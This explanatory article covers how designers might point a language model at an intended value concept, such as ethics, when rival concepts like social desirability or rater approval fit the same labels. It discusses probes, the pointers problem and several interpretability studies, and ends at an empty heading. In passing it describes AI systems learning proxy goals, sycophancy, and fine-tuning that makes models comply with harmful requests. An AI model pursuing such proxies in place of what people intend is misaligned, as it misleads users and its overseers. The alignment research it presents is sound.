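# Picking out the intended value concept among correlated concepts in a language model

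## A model can hold many concepts that fit the same examples

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. To predict well, it has to keep track of much of what people write about, and researchers have found traces of concepts inside such networks, such as the language of a passage, the sentiment of a review and the truth of a statement. A designer who wants a model to act on a value, such as what is ethical, might therefore look for the model's own concept of it and build on that. But examples taken from everyday questions also fit other concepts, because the ethical answer to most of these questions is also what the user wants, what sounds socially acceptable and what a helpful assistant would say.

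The *intended concept* is the one the designer wants. A *rival concept* is another concept in the model that gives the same answers on the training examples. The two give the same answer on an *agreement case* and different answers on a *conflict case*. *Underdetermination* means that the available examples fit several concepts equally well. This problem belongs partly to interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, and partly to alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

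### Activations, probes and reward models

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand numbers long, which can be treated as a vector, *h*. Many concepts seem to correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these vectors, so the further *h* lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept applies to the text. This is a simplification, since a concept may also appear as a more complicated pattern that no single direction captures.

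A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on activations to detect a concept. The researcher collects examples and labels each one 1 (the concept applies) or 0 (it does not). For each example, the probe computes a weighted sum of the activations *h* plus a bias *b*, *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*, and converts it into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). A loss function measures how far these probabilities are from the labels, usually as −log *p* for an example labeled 1 and −log(1 − *p*) for one labeled 0. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the total loss is small. The weights *w* then define a direction, which may not represent the concept that the labels name.

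Fine-tuning changes the language model itself, whereas training a probe does not. In fine-tuning, developers take a model pretrained on a very large body of text and continue training it on a smaller set of examples that show the behaviour they want. The labels, preferences or rewards that a model or probe learns from are its *training signal*. A common source of that signal is a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and scores the response's quality with a single number. Developers typically show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train the reward model to score that one higher. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards responses with high scores. If the reward model tracks a rival concept, reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards that concept too.

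Researchers often report a probe's performance as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means the probe puts every pair in the wrong order. The value depends on which cases the researcher chose for the test.

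### The pointers problem

Labels can miss what people care about for a reason that has little to do with neural networks. In *The Pointers Problem*, alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020) argues that people mostly value latent variables, which are things that a model of the world includes to explain observations but that aren't observed directly. For example, the eyes receive light, and the brain infers a tree. Another person's happiness is also latent, because a smile and a grimace can look alike. People also value the true state of these things rather than their own estimate of it. Someone whose friend is missing wants the friend to be happy, whether or not the news ever arrives.

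Suppose an AI tries to learn a person's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. The person ranks such a world low if the pictures happen to include a news broadcast about mass graves, and otherwise doesn't notice the genocide. The AI may conclude that the person wants mass killings to stay out of the news. Here, "no genocide is happening" is the intended concept and "no genocide is in the news" is a rival. The rankings fit the rival better because the person ranked worlds with unreported genocides as if no genocide were happening.

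Wentworth defines the pointers problem as specifying which variables in the world, or in another agent's model of the world, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Some latent variables have no counterpart, as when a person values the happiness of ghosts, which don't exist. An AI that adopts the human model of the world inherits its errors, but the things people value may not be defined in a better model.

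Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave the pointers problem its name, divides it into several related problems in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021). His example is depression, which people speak of as one underlying condition but many psychologists regard as a set of symptoms that reinforce each other. An AI might model every symptom and every link between them and still have no variable for "depression". It could then easily end up with the wrong goal of convincing people that depression is cured. Demski proposes asking that the AI's estimate track the true state of the thing, as far as people can judge. He warns against asking only that it match what people believe, though the two targets coincide wherever those beliefs are correct.

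### Having a concept and having a pointer to it

A language model learns from human writing, so it seems less likely than Demski's imagined AI to lack the human concept altogether. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a similar objection in the comments on Wentworth's essay. He argued that an advanced AI would probably understand very well what people mean by their English words. The matching variables would then exist in the AI, and an English sentence would be enough to find them. Making the AI care about them would be a further task, which he called the motivation problem. He compared it to meeting an alien who, after a long conversation, shares the human concept of happiness but doesn't care whether humans are happy. He thought this problem was quite different from the one about ghosts.

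Wentworth replied that if a model has a concept, pointing to it is possible in principle, but designers still need a way to do so. He imagined an AI trained to receive a reward each time a button is pressed, and a person who promises to press it in return for a fusion generator design. The AI may know exactly what the person means, but a design with harmful side effects still earns the reward if the person discovers them only after pressing the button. To base a training signal on "what I meant", designers first need to know which internal variables represent that meaning, or have another way to point to them.

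Another participant doubted the premise. An AI's concept of a fusion generator might cover whatever produces fusion most efficiently, while the human concept includes safety requirements that nobody thinks to mention. Fluent use of a word is weak evidence that an AI shares the human concept, because a system can predict how people will react to a phrase without always applying it to the same things they do.

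Ngo also objected that what counts as a pointer would vary with the listener. For an alien who obeys every command it understands, a precise phrase is enough. A second alien might need a few labelled examples, and a third might need a surgeon to identify the right cluster of neurons. Wentworth accepted this but held that the task is the same each time, because the phrase, examples or neurons must indicate the intended thing and nothing else. The second and third cases closely resemble work on language models, where developers fine-tune on labelled examples and researchers search activations with probes. Much of the disagreement is over how widely to apply the word "pointer". The two positions are compatible in practice, since neither implies that a model will act on a concept merely because it has one.

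### Training towards a concept the model already has

Ngo's argument still gives reason for hope. Nobody has written down human values in full, but if a pretrained model already has a usable concept of them, designers only have to point to that concept, which takes much less information than spelling the values out. Demski calls this a compressed pointer, meaning a small specification from which a system can learn the rest.

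Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning hypothetical AI systems that would learn the way the human brain does, has proposed a way to make such a system value a chosen concept. In his model, one part of the system produces thoughts and another, the value function, rates how appealing each thought is. A thought's appeal is roughly a weighted average of the appeal of the concepts in it. For example, a person whose idol declares a love of the moon may come to like the moon too, and will then be drawn to lunar trading cards and appalled by a plot to blow the moon up. Byrnes suggests doing the same to an AI on purpose. Designers would wait until the AI has learned the concept "human flourishing" from human language, find the activations that go with it, and edit the value function to give those activations a very high value. They might set the value of everything else to zero. The AI would then be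 drawn to plans that involve human flourishing and repelled by plans to end it.

The weak point of Byrnes's proposal is finding the right activations. One method would be to show the AI videos and record which neurons are active when a character says the words "human flourishing". Byrnes notes that those neurons might instead represent a person saying the words, or a person saying them in a video. Every clip in the collection fits all these concepts, so the clips alone can't show which one the neurons represent. He suggests further interpretability work on the candidate neurons, such as studying when they are active and what they connect to.

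He describes a similar difficulty with honesty. A clip in which Alice deceives Bob may lead the AI to object to deception by anyone, whereas the designers want it to object to its own. They could label the AI's own conduct instead, but people can only label the lies they detect, so the labels would fit "I was caught saying something dishonest" as well as "I said something dishonest".

These arguments concern a kind of AI that nobody has built. An ordinary language model has no separate value function to edit, and the nearest equivalent would be to use a probe's reading as a reward. Byrnes presented the plan as mediocre but possibly good enough. He worried that "human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations that could stop going together as the AI learned more, even if the designers had found the right bundle. He has since moved further away from the plan. *Notes on technical alignment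 via human-like social drives* (2026) starts instead from the drives behind human compassion and pride. In it, Byrnes says he does not know how to install a complicated goal, described in natural language, in an AI that optimises ruthlessly. He has more hope for concepts that are simple or concrete, or that can be checked immediately against ground truth, though most value concepts are neither simple nor easy to check.

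### Why the labels cannot settle the choice

The difficulty common to the news reports, the videos and the lies has a short formal statement. Let the training set consist of examples *x*₁ to *x*ₙ with labels *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. Suppose that the model holds concepts *c*₁ to *c*ₖ and that each of them gives the correct label on every example, so that *c*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ for all *i* and *j*. Take any loss that compares answers with labels:

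*L*(*c*) = ℓ(*c*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + ℓ(*c*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)

The terms on the right are the same for each of these concepts, so *L*(*c*₁) = *L*(*c*₂) = … = *L*(*c*ₖ) for every choice of ℓ. No loss computed from those labels alone can rank the concepts. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of probability. If two concepts predict the data equally well, the data don't change their relative odds, so any preference the learner has between them comes from its prior.

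An example with two concepts and four cases illustrates this. Let *c*₁ be "this is ethical" and *c*₂ be "this sounds socially acceptable".

| Case | Ethical (*c*₁) | Sounds acceptable (*c*₂) | In the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passer-by returns a lost wallet | yes | yes | yes |
| A man mocks a grieving colleague | no | no | yes |
| A clerk exposes her popular employer's fraud at his retirement dinner | yes | no | no |
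| A courteous salesman talks a confused widower into insurance he does not need | no | yes | no |

Suppose yes is coded as +1 and no as −1, and a probe computes the score *s* = *a*·*c*₁ + *b*·*c*₂. The score is *a* + *b* for the wallet and −(*a* + *b*) for the mockery, so the training loss depends only on *a* + *b*. A probe with *a* = 4 and *b* = 0 uses only ethics, one with *a* = 0 and *b* = 4 uses only acceptability, and one with *a* = *b* = 2 weights them equally. All three have a total loss of about 0.036. For the clerk, the score is *a* − *b*, so the first probe gives a 98% probability that her act is ethical, the second gives 2%, and the third gives 50%.

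A researcher who tests the second probe only on the wallet and mockery cases will report an AUROC of 1 for ethics, but its AUROC is 0 on the clerk and salesman cases and 0.5 on all four together. The four cases form four pairs of one ethical and one unethical case, and the probe ranks one pair correctly, ranks one incorrectly and ties on two.

A thousand more examples like the wallet and the mockery would not change this. Demski uses the standard term, non-identifiability, for when many possibilities remain consistent with the data no matter how much of it arrives. He also reports Stuart Armstrong's result that preferring simple hypotheses does not solve this problem when learning values from human behaviour, because some simple explanations of what people do have the values exactly reversed. Labelled examples are better evidence than behaviour in this respect, because a reversed concept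 would get the wallet wrong. But simplicity may still favour an unintended concept that gets the wallet right, and "sounds acceptable" could well be the simpler of the two concepts in the table.

When several concepts fit the same examples, the details of learning usually determine which one a real network uses. These details include the starting weights, any penalty on large weights, and how strongly each concept shows in the activations, which some researchers try to capture in a fitted number called feature strength. None of these is necessarily related to what the designer intended.

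A conflict case can give a better reason for breaking the tie. Adding the clerk case to the training set with the label "yes" raises the acceptability probe's loss from 0.036 to about 4.05, but the ethics probe's loss only to about 0.054. With *k* concepts, *k* − 1 well-chosen conflict cases are always enough to eliminate the rivals, and fewer may be enough. However, researchers dispute how large *k* is, and a designer has to think of a rival before building a case against it. The labeller also has to judge by the intended concept. A labeller who goes by what sounds acceptable will label the clerk case "no", and training will eliminate the intended concept instead.

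## Naming the intended concept and listing its rivals

To find conflict cases, the designer first writes down the intended concept as a question that a person could answer about a single example. "Is this reply good?" is too loose, because one labeller may read it as "is it true?" and another as "is it polite?" "Is this reply morally right, counting everyone it affects?" is harder to answer, but it rules those readings out. The designer then lists other questions that would produce the same labels on the examples at hand.

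### Five candidates and five requests

Suppose each example is a user's request to a chat model together with a proposed reply, and the label is yes or no. At least five concepts could lie behind the labels:

- Ethics: the reply is morally right, counting everyone it affects.
- User intent: the reply gives the user what he or she was trying to get by asking.
- Social desirability: the reply would look proper and pleasant to people in general.
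- Rater approval: a person whom the developer pays to score replies would score this one highly, with the time and knowledge that person has.
- Assistant persona: the reply is what the assistant would typically say, meaning the helpful, honest character that developers train a chat model to play by default.

The table applies them to a user's request for an opinion on whether a business plan is good, and to some similar requests. The entries are judgements, and a reader may dispute some.

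| Request and proposed reply | Ethics | User intent | Social desirability | Rater approval | Assistant persona | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks if a sound business plan is good. The reply praises it. | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | agreement |
| A user asks if a meal-delivery plan is good before borrowing money for it. It loses money on every box. The reply praises it and leaves that out. | no | no | yes | yes | no | conflict |
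| A shopkeeper asks for a letter to frighten a competitor into closing. The reply supplies a threatening one. | no | yes | no | no | no | conflict |
| A nurse asks for the maximum dose of a drug, to check a prescription that looks wrong. The reply declines and tells her to ask a doctor. | no | no | yes | yes | yes | conflict |
| A man asks for a crude wedding speech about his brother, who wants one. The reply supplies it. | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | conflict |

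A designer who adds only the flawed plan can't tell whether a probe has learned ethics, user intent or the assistant persona, because all three give "no". If ethics is the intended concept, two other cases are enough to separate it from its four rivals. Labelling the reply to the nurse's request "no" counts against social desirability, rater approval and the persona, and labelling the threatening letter "no" counts against user intent. If user intent is the intended concept, the letter alone is enough, with the label "yes", because the other four concepts all give "no".

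Small differences in wording can change an entry. For example, if the user with the flawed plan has already decided to drop it and only wants cheering up, praise fits the user's intent. The persona column depends on the model, since one developer's assistant may answer the nurse and another's may not. A designer can fill in that column by running the model and the rater column by asking raters, but has to argue for each entry in the ethics column. If the same raters also supply the training labels, no label can help rule out rater approval.

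### Evidence from activations

A probe can single out one of these concepts only if the model represents it separately from the others. The clearest evidence that a model can do this with closely related concepts comes from work on the harmfulness of a request and the model's refusal to carry it out. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so the two usually occur together, and earlier researchers often treated them as one. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the exceptions, which are harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones, much like the nurse's, that it refused.

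They studied three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters and recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. At each point, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused, did the same for harmless requests that it accepted, and checked which average the conflict cases resembled more. At the end of the request, the conflict cases mostly grouped by harmfulness, but after the formatting tokens they grouped by whether the model refused.

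Subtracting one group's average from the other's gave a harmfulness direction at the first point and a refusal direction at the second. Cosine similarity, a common way to compare directions, is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. That is low, but vectors from two different points in a text may differ for other reasons, so the figure alone is weak evidence that the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately.

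Zhao and colleagues also used steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. Steering with either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so they couldn't tell from refusals whether the directions did different things. They added a question after each request asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the model normally replies "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This difference is much stronger evidence than the cosine that the two directions are distinct.

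Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned models on between 50 and 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harmfulness reading of those requests hardly changed. Training can therefore change what a model does while leaving its concept of harm almost intact. The reading still misses many harmful requests, though. As a detector on Qwen2, it caught 75% of harmful requests reworded to be persuasive, while Llama Guard 3, a model built to classify unsafe text, caught 17.8%. On harmful requests wrapped in ready-made jailbreak templates (text designed to get past a model's safety training), the reading caught 53.5% and Llama Guard 3 caught 91.4%.

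Harmfulness is narrower than ethics, and refusal is something a model does rather than a standard for judging replies. The evidence on ethics and social convention more closely matches the concepts in the table but is weaker. Much of it uses Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined seven base models, which had only been pretrained, and a version of each that had been fine-tuned to follow requests. They used about 200 scenarios for each of the five foundations, plus a control set of breaches of social convention, and computed directions from the differences in average activations. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

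The directions separated moral content from the social-convention baseline in all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, but sometimes only slightly. Yu and colleagues report that every AUROC was above 0.55, a threshold only a little better than chance, and they took each figure from the layer with the greatest separation. In the smaller of the two Llama base models, the moral posts fell on the wrong side of the baseline in a third of the layers.

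Fine-tuning affected the separation between ethics and convention differently across models. In the small Llama model, the share of reversed layers fell from 33% to 4%, and the separation for care grew. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the separation shrank for all five foundations. A designer who finds ethics and convention well separated in one model therefore can't assume the same of another, even if both were pretrained on similar text.

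The assistant persona has been mapped in the most detail. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told three chat models to play 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and asked each character the same 240 questions. They averaged the activations over each character's answers to get one vector per role, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors varied most. On the first component, the models' default assistant was almost at one extreme, near roles such as reviewer and consultant, while bards and ghosts were at the other end. On the next nine components, the assistant was well inside the range.

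Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the default assistant's average activation and the average across all the roles the model fully played. They computed this axis in instruction-tuned models and used it to steer two base models. The base models then more often described themselves as therapists or consultants, and as friendly or kind. The assistant persona thus seems to draw on concepts of helpful people that the model learned before assistant training, so a probe trained on a base model may also detect this persona.

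In Qwen 3 32B, the characters "angel" and "demon" lay at a similar distance from the assistant persona, but the model gave harmful answers more often after playing the demon. Distance from the assistant was moderately correlated with the rate of harmful answers in that experiment (0.39 to 0.52), and answers from the assistant's end of the axis were very rarely harmful. In ordinary conversations, the axis might therefore be mistaken for a measure of good conduct, but the angel and the demon are a conflict case, where persona and ethics diverge.

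The closest evidence on rater approval concerns sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) reports probes trained on five sycophancy datasets in two small Llama models. The datasets fell into two clusters, and a probe trained on one dataset worked well on others in its cluster but poorly on the other cluster. Projecting the activations onto directions taken from sycophantic and blunt characters improved transfer. The split may mean that "pleasing the person" is two concepts, though Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether such clusters belong to the model or come from the way they built the directions. Flattering a user also differs from satisfying a rater who reads the exchange later, so these results provide little evidence for the rater column. None of these studies tests user intent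 as a separate direction or compares all five candidates in one model on the same cases.

### Evidence from survey answers

Psychologists have long known that people shade their answers towards what others will view favourably, a tendency called social desirability bias. Research on this bias in language models has mostly looked at their answers rather than their activations. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. People regard high scores on the first four traits and low scores on neuroticism as desirable.

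The main experiment varied only the number of questions per prompt. When GPT-4 received twenty questions at once instead of one, its scores moved towards the desirable end on every trait, by an average of 0.82 points on a five-point scale, or 1.20 times the standard deviation among people. Several questions together make a personality test easier to recognise, and with five, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified one more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect as asking five questions. Reversing the wording of the items roughly halved the shift, so a tendency to agree with any item explains only part of it.

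These models are old, but later work found the same tendency in newer ones and tried to isolate it. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models answer as 50 invented people whose personality profiles they had set in advance. Each model answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. For each trait, the researchers divided the average shift between the two sets of answers by the standard deviation of the shifts. This standardized shift was consistently large on ordinary rating scales. All nine models could therefore answer either as the described person would or as an impressive person would, which suggests that they distinguish the two.

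Okada and colleagues' remedy is also useful outside questionnaires. They paired statements about different traits that were almost equally desirable, with an average gap of 0.03 on a nine-point scale, and asked which statement fitted better. The shift became much smaller, while the scores still largely recovered the invented profiles. Because social desirability favors neither statement in such a pair, the choice has to depend on something else. Examples where the rival concept favors neither answer are a third kind, alongside agreement and conflict cases. They are often easier to write than conflict cases, because they don't need a situation in which the right answer looks bad.

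In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models and about 500 people per survey to judge short descriptions of job applicants, tenants, workers and immigrants that varied in several attributes at once. This method reduces socially desirable answering in people because it hides what the study is about, but it did not do so in the models. The German respondents felt less close to Muslims and to people from mainly Muslim countries, while some models rated Syrians significantly better than Poles or Ukrainians. Models also rated men up to 0.26 points worse than women on a seven-point scale, while the human respondents showed no significant difference.

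An impartial judge would give no weight to these attributes, so the difference should be zero if the model is impartial. A wish to look unprejudiced could push the difference past zero, as happened here. The effect was strongest in instruction-tuned models and for attributes that people often discuss as sources of bias, such as gender and race. Weeber and colleagues also found that bias against marginalised groups persisted in less explicit tests. They attribute the pattern to fine-tuning that teaches socially desirable answers. This is plausible, but answers alone can't show which concept produced them. A model could also give extra weight to disadvantaged groups because of a moral view about making up for past treatment.

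### Few rivals or many

A real model may contain many more rivals than the table's five, and researchers disagree about how many. The disagreement began with work on truth. Collin Burns and his colleagues had proposed finding what a model represents as true, without labels, by looking for a feature of the activations that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. In 2022 Burns argued that a model would contain only a few features that behave like truth in this way, so researchers could list them and work out which one matched what the model itself represents as true.

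Robert Huben, another AI researcher, expected many rivals, as did Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. A model predicts text better if it keeps track of what many different people believe. To continue a letter from someone who thinks the Moon landings were faked, it needs some information about what that person believes, and those beliefs can be as consistent as anyone's. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect more sophisticated searches to find simulated beliefs too, alongside the model's own. In some of their experiments, the search did find a fictional character's opinion.

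Farquhar and colleagues also proved that any way of sorting questions into yes and no can pass the consistency test perfectly, so by that test the intended concept has unlimited rivals. But they point out that the proof doesn't show that a probe would learn such an arbitrary sorting, or that a linear probe could express it. The dispute is about which features a model represents strongly enough for a probe to find.

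In 2023, the AI researcher Fabien Roger built several distinct probes that were all accurate. This is some evidence that the intended concept has many rivals, but distinct probes can also detect the same concept. If a model stores a concept twice, in two separate groups of activations, a probe that reads the first group and a probe that reads the second will have directions at right angles and still give the same answer in every case. Several accurate directions count as several concepts only if their probes give different answers in some case that matters.

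A middle position is that a model might have one general mechanism for predicting what a given person would say, rather than storing each person's beliefs separately. The rivals would then all have the form "what person X thinks", and examples that vary X while the right answer stays fixed would count against all of them at once. The work on the Assistant Axis gives this some support, because it found that several hundred characters differed mainly along a few dimensions. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation among the characters' role vectors. However, those vectors reflect manner as well as belief, and the components leave 30% of the variation unexplained.

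The number of rivals matters less if the designer knows what they are. If each new case could be chosen to rule out half the remaining candidates, ten cases would reduce a thousand candidates to about one, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Without a list, the designer has to use varied examples and hope that each rival fails on at least one. Suppose each rival agrees with the intended concept on 90% of such examples, independently each time. The probability that a rival fits all of 50 examples is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so about 5 of a thousand rivals would remain. If the rivals agree on 99% of examples, about 605 would remain. Listing the close rivals is therefore more useful than listing many distant ones.

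Value concepts probably have more rivals than truth does. People who agree on nearly all everyday facts still disagree about euthanasia, taxation or eating meat, and tracking each outlook can help a model predict their writing. Logical consistency is even less useful for picking out the intended value concept than for picking out truth, because "this is acceptable" and "this is not acceptable" are opposites, just as "this is right" and "this is wrong" are.

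### Natural abstractions

In "Alignment by Default" (2020), John Wentworth gave a reason to expect that a model will at least contain the intended concept. He proposed that some concepts are natural abstractions, meaning that many different learners would arrive at them because they capture the information about one part of the world that is useful elsewhere. For example, a distant observer who knows that something is a tree can infer a lot about it, and would learn almost nothing more from the position of each cell. If human values are also a natural abstraction, a model trained only to predict the world or human writing might form a usable concept of them.

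In the three models Lu and colleagues compared, the broad distinction between assistant-like and fantastical characters recurred more consistently than finer distinctions did. The roles' positions along the first component, which captures the broad distinction, had a correlation above 0.92 for every pair of models. On the third component, Qwen and Llama had a similarity of only 0.56, and Gemma's component was nearly unrelated to either. All three models learned from large amounts of human writing, so even the strong agreement could come from similar text rather than from the structure of the world.

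Naturalness would also not help us choose between the candidates in the table. Knowing what other people approve of is useful almost everywhere, and a learner can observe approval more directly than whether an act was right. Social desirability and rater approval may therefore be at least as natural as ethics. If Wentworth's hypothesis holds, we can rule out the strange and arbitrary rivals, but the ones that are hardest to tell from the target remain.

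### Whether "ethics" names one concept

The natural-abstraction argument depends on there being a single moral concept for learners to converge on. Psychologists disagree about whether people have one. In Moral Foundations Theory, care, loyalty and the other foundations are partly separate concerns, while a competing account reduces all moral judgement to perceived harm. If these concerns are also partly separate in a language model, a designer who looks for "the ethics direction" may find a blend of them, in proportions that depend on the training examples.

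In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each of six moral foundations, the usual five and liberty, in three small base models. Each probe was trained on 32 sentence pairs, each matching a sentence with moral content to a neutral one. In the main model, the six probe directions had an average cosine of 0.26 with one another, compared with 0.013 for six probes built the same way for non-moral concepts such as tense and topic. The moral directions are therefore distinct but overlap somewhat.

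If *k* directions of equal length all have a cosine of about *c* with one another, the single direction that best summarises them accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)/*k* of their variation, which is a measure of how much they share. With *k* = 6 and *c* = 0.26, this is 38%, compared with 100% for one common "ethics" direction and 17% for six unrelated directions. The shared part may be emotional rather than moral, since sentences about cruelty or betrayal are also emotionally charged. Reblitz-Richardson had no set of emotional but non-moral sentences to rule this out.

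Dilemmas fit the idea of a single concept even less well. Reblitz-Richardson trained further probes on situations that set two foundations against each other, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. On average, the directions for the two foundations accounted for only about 12% of the dilemma direction, compared with about 4% for unrelated foundations. A probe trained on simple cases of care and simple cases of authority may therefore be of little use when the two conflict, which is where people most want guidance. All these probes also separate moral content from neutral content, so they can detect that a sentence raises a question of loyalty but not whether the loyal act was right.

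The model's divisions may not match the theory's either. The theory groups care with fairness and liberty, and sanctity with loyalty and authority, but Reblitz-Richardson most often found care grouped with sanctity. With only six foundations, the statistical test was too weak to reject the theory's grouping. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differed more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. If a model has one strong refusal concept and several weaker concepts of harm, a probe given mixed examples could easily learn refusal instead of harm.

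This gives designers a reason to choose a narrower target where they can, though a language model might still have a general concept of ethics that combines the foundations in a way a single direction can't capture. For the flawed business plan, designers could ask labellers whether the reply leaves out a fact that would change the user's decision to borrow. Labellers could check that against the plan without first agreeing on how much weight to give honesty against kindness.

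## Which concept wins when the examples do not decide

Even after the target concept is narrowed, another concept may still fit all the training labels. For example, "this reply leaves out a fact that would change the user's decision" may agree with "this reply sounds enthusiastic" on every training example. The labels then give no basis for choosing between the two concepts, but the trained classifier usually follows one of them when they disagree. Experiments suggest that we can often predict which one. It tends to be the concept that is easier to read from the network's activations, which may not be the one the designer meant.

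### Shortcut learning and simplicity bias

In shortcut learning, a network relies on a cue that solves the training task but fails elsewhere. For example, an image classifier may identify a cow by the grass in the background instead of by the animal itself. A common explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on a simple rule when more complicated rules fit the data equally well.

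In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied this with artificial images of objects that varied in shape, texture and colour. In some training sets, two attributes always went together (every triangle might be red, for example), so either one was enough to predict the label. They trained two standard image networks and measured how accurately a linear classifier could recover each attribute from the activations. The classifier always recovered one attribute much more accurately than the other. It recovered colour better than shape and shape better than texture, and the order was the same in untrained networks. In some layers, training made the less recoverable attribute even harder to recover than it had been at the start.

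Hermann and Lampinen also paired an easy feature with a hard one that took a more complicated calculation. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did. In some cases the network suppressed the hard feature even though the easy one predicted the label less well. A few conflict cases may therefore not be enough to pick out the intended concept if it is much harder to compute than its rival. Complexity isn't the only influence, according to a later work that drew on these experiments, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024).

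A network that relies on a correlated shortcut usually still represents the intended concept. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* tests for this by retraining only the network's last layer on examples that break the correlation, then measuring how well the new layer reads the intended feature. The feature is often still readable, so a designer who later finds such examples may be able to recover it without retraining the whole network.

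Language models take shortcuts too. One experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used restaurant reviews filtered so that every positive review mentioned the ambiance and no negative review did. A model that learned to judge sentiment from these reviews predicted "positive" when a review mentioned the ambiance.

### Thirty-seven features in competition

Most of this earlier work examined why networks generalise badly. A 2026 study examined whether one could predict which concept would win. The researcher did part of the work with an automated research system built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The study used 37 two-valued features of a passage of text. Some concern surface or style, such as whether the passage is in Spanish or English, or whether it is formal or casual. Others concern content, such as whether the passage contains a clear falsehood.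 A few are mechanical marks, such as a random string of characters inserted once.

Each contest pits two features against each other in a two-by-two grid. The table shows the grid for language and code.

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | training, class X | held out |
| English | held out | training, class Y |

The training data contains only Spanish code and English prose, so the language of a passage and whether it is code each predict the label perfectly. The researcher then tests the classifier on Spanish prose and English code. A fine-tuned model grouped the Spanish prose with the Spanish code and the English code with the English prose, so it had learned to tell Spanish from English rather than code from prose.

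The 37 features form 666 pairs, and 663 of them gave workable grids. The researcher trained on each pair in both combinations, for example Spanish code against English prose and English code against Spanish prose, for a total of 1,326 contests. One AI model wrote the passages, using the same pool of topics for both classes, and another checked that each passage had the intended features. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and compared fine-tuning the whole model with training a linear probe on activations averaged over all of a passage's tokens.

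To score a contest, the researcher used log-odds. If a classifier gives probability *p* to one answer, the log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), in units called nats. Zero nats is an even chance and 5 nats is odds of about 148 to 1. Let *d*(A, B) be the average log-odds in the two held-out cells, counted as positive when the classifier follows feature A and negative when it follows B. Feature strength is a number *s* for each feature, chosen so that across all the pairs

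*d*(A, B) ≈ *s*(A) − *s*(B)

If concept A has strength 12 and concept B has strength 4, the classifier should favor A over B by about 8 nats. Adding the same constant to every strength does not change this prediction. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game.

The researcher left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the remaining pairs and predicted the winner of the missing pair. The predictions were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes, compared with 50% for guessing. The features also form a fairly strict ranking. When A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C 98.4% of the time with fine-tuning and 99.7% of the time with probes. Differences in length, topic or paragraph layout predicted the winner about as well as chance, so they are unlikely to explain the ranking.

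The researcher describes the study as slightly less rigorous than a mid-project update from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Nobody reviewed the code in detail, and the AI tools sometimes misunderstood instructions. The researcher thinks at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right, and worries most about how the tools generated the passages. With so many contests, the ranking is unlikely to be pure noise, but a systematic fault in the passages could affect many contests at once. For instance, passages written by an AI may be only weakly dishonest when they are meant to contain lies, but thoroughly Spanish when they are meant to be in Spanish.

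### Where lying, harmfulness and sycophancy rank

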